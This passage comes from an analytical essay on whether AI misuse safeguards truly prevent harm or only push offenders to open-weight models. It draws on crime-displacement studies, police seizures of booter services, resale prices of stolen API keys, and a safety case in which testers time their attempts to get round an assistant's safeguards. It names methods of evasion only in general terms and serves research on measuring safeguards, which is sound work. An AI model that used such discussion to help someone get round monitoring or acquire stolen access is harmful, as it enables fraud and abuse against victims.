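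Tests of r can also mislead. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) found that the most useful answers came from two open-weight models trained to drop their safeguards. Those models may not have been more capable, because the others were still refusing requests. To estimate r, researchers would have to compare an open-weight model with a closed one whose safeguards are switched off.

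### Most blocked crime doesn't simply move

Criminologists have decades of evidence on something close to w. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens. Of the 572 tests for side effects in those evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell among targets the project did not cover.

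The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that offenders moved to another time in 36% of the tests that looked for this, to another target in 33%, to another place in 23% and to another method in 22% (11 of 49 tests). Changing methods is the closest match to changing AI models, but 49 tests are not many. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime tended to move elsewhere than was prevented.

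A later review of 43 studies of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was uncommon.

None of these percentages can replace w, because they count tests that found some displacement, not offenders who switched. A test can also miss an offender who moves to another city or takes up internet fraud. Some changes are easy to overlook. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes how, after the port of Rotterdam tightened security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, using their access to get round the checks. Hackers who use a customer's stolen key similarly rely on the provider's trust in that customer.

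Displacement is often partial because moving takes effort. A casual shoplifter won't cross town to steal from another supermarket, and a burglar knows some streets better than others. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that career criminals are more likely to switch than opportunists, so the skilled criminal in the table has a higher w than the novice.

Software removes much of this effort. Someone refused by Claude can open another website and type the same request in seconds. Running a large model on rented computers is less familiar and takes more work, so the findings on physical crime probably apply better to people who would have to set up a model themselves than to those who can use a hosted one.

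Honest users adapt quickly when a service is blocked. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that individual productivity recovered quickly after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose, as did use of one version of the anonymity network Tor. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) searched scientific preprints for words typical of ChatGPT and estimated that its use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not allow it. However, demand for help with English may also have been higher in those countries. Users in both studies were still turning to ChatGPT, so the studies are better evidence that a block is easy to evade than that people accept a substitute.

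### Websites that came back within a day

Police action against "booters" is a closer test. These websites charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with internet traffic, so customers without technical skill can knock a rival gamer or a school offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks what happened after police seized 48 of the largest booters in December 2022, about half of those then operating.

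Twenty-five of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. Traffic to their new addresses was 80–90% lower than to the old ones, so they had lost most of their customers. The worldwide number of attacks fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks as smaller services started up. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all 11 came back and the number of attacks hardly changed.

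If attacks fell by 30% immediately and then recovered at a steady rate over six weeks, the first seizures prevented slightly less than a week's worth of attacks. That estimate may be too high, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

The lost traffic shows why a provider's own records are a poor guide to displacement. The operation would have looked like a lasting success to someone who counted only visits to the seized booters and their replacements. The sites' customers seem to have gone elsewhere or given up, while new customers or new services brought the number of attacks back up.

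Booters also had to stay online and attract customers, which gave the police something to seize, whereas nobody can seize every copy of a downloaded model. The booter results therefore suggest that w for software can be high within weeks, even when the police also act against the substitutes.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out deterrence because it affects people before they become misusers. If fear of being caught makes 5% of would-be misusers give up, and monitoring prevents 11% of the misuse by the rest, the total prevented is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.11, or about 15%. Most studies couldn't detect a deterrent effect that small, but it would increase the benefit by about 40%. Fear can also reduce the benefit by making people start on an open-weight model, which lowers *a*.

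The formula also ignores delay, since it treats someone who succeeds after three months of trying the same as someone who succeeds in a day. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a model based on time instead. Testers try to get round an AI assistant's safeguards, and the developer records how long each harmful answer takes them, adding time for bans. Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of causing harm grows with the time they spend trying, and how long novices are willing to continue.

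Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and could get ten a day from an unguarded model. If getting round the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 30 as they would otherwise have had on day 10. Safeguards work against everyone who gives up between day 10 and day 30.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain values, and it covers only novices with less than $30,000. They measure an assistant's risk against the risk that would exist if the company had not released it. A better open-weight model raises that second risk, so a closed assistant can appear to add less risk even as the total grows.

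Once a blocked user has moved to a model at home, the provider can't detect any later plans, a further drawback that the formula leaves out.

Monitoring also burdens lawful users. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1,000 of them. Suppose the 100 malicious users would all have succeeded without monitoring, and the provider blocks 60 of them. With the values above, this prevents 57 cases of misuse before a comparable open-weight model exists and 21 afterwards. The number of lawful users flagged for each case prevented rises from about 18 to 48.

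### What the price of stolen access could reveal

Criminals trade access to AI models, and the price they pay can show how well a control works. Hughes and colleagues argue that changes in the price of sexual deepfakes could likewise indicate how well safeguards are working. They found sellers offering to digitally undress women for $1 a picture in 2023.

Researchers have tracked illicit sellers' prices for other online accounts. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 Google accounts from illicit sellers over ten months. The price fell by 30–40% as sellers found cheap ways to pass Google's telephone check, and stopped falling when Google penalised the phone companies the sellers were abusing.

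The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a daily index of the price of verifying a fake account on more than 500 platforms. The average was $4.93 in Japan, where photo ID rules and the cost of SIM cards push prices up, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Even the Japanese price wouldn't deter a thief who needs one account, but someone who needs thousands would pay nearly $5,000 for every thousand.

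A similar index for AI could track the price of stolen keys before and after a wave of bans or the release of a strong open-weight model. Price alone would be ambiguous, so the index would also need to track sales, or at least the number of keys on offer.

| What has changed | Price of stolen access | Number sold |
|---|---|---|
| Bans make working keys scarcer | Rises | Falls |
| Buyers move to open-weight models | Falls | Falls |
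| Keys become easier to steal | Falls | Rises |
| More criminals want closed models | Rises | Rises |

Only the second row shows displacement to open-weight models, but a seller who saw just the falling price might conclude that keys had become easier to steal.

Researchers can collect the prices. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compared 20 services that resell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, ten of which charged less than 95% of the official price. It left out services that require cryptocurrency or have no English interface, which may be the ones many criminals use. Researchers would also have to check what they were buying, since a low price may mean that a key is fake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found resellers making false claims about which model they supplied, and Hughes and colleagues saw a growing number of scams involving access to Claude.

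### Telling fear from switching

Researchers can't tell from prices whether a buyer who disappeared gave up or switched to a free model. To find out, they need to vary the threat of being caught and measure the harm itself, whatever its source.

The British police came close to doing this with booters. From December 2017 to June 2018, they paid for search adverts warning people in Britain that booter attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and their effect disappeared soon after they stopped. The researchers counted attacks rather than visits to particular websites, so customers who switched booters would still have appeared in the figures.

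AI companies and police forces could show similar adverts to people who search for uncensored models in some regions but not others, then compare reports of fraud or deepfakes between the regions. But victims often live far from the offender, which would make the comparison less accurate. Sexual deepfakes of classmates or former partners may be the best place to start, since offender and victim usually live in the same area.

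Providers could also introduce a new measure to some users before others. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that these accounts became less active when X began showing users' locations. An AI company could randomly choose which accounts first see a notice that it reports serious threats to the police, without weakening anyone's safeguards. Fewer harmful requests from those accounts would show that the notice changed behaviour on the service, but not whether the users had given up or gone elsewhere.

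Researchers could measure r more directly with an experiment. They would give skilled testers a harmless stand-in for a criminal task, such as breaking into a practice network, and randomly assign each tester either a closed model without safeguards or the best open-weight model. If 40% succeeded with the closed model and 30% with the open-weight model, r would be 0.75 for that task. They would need to repeat the test after each major release, because r could change within months.
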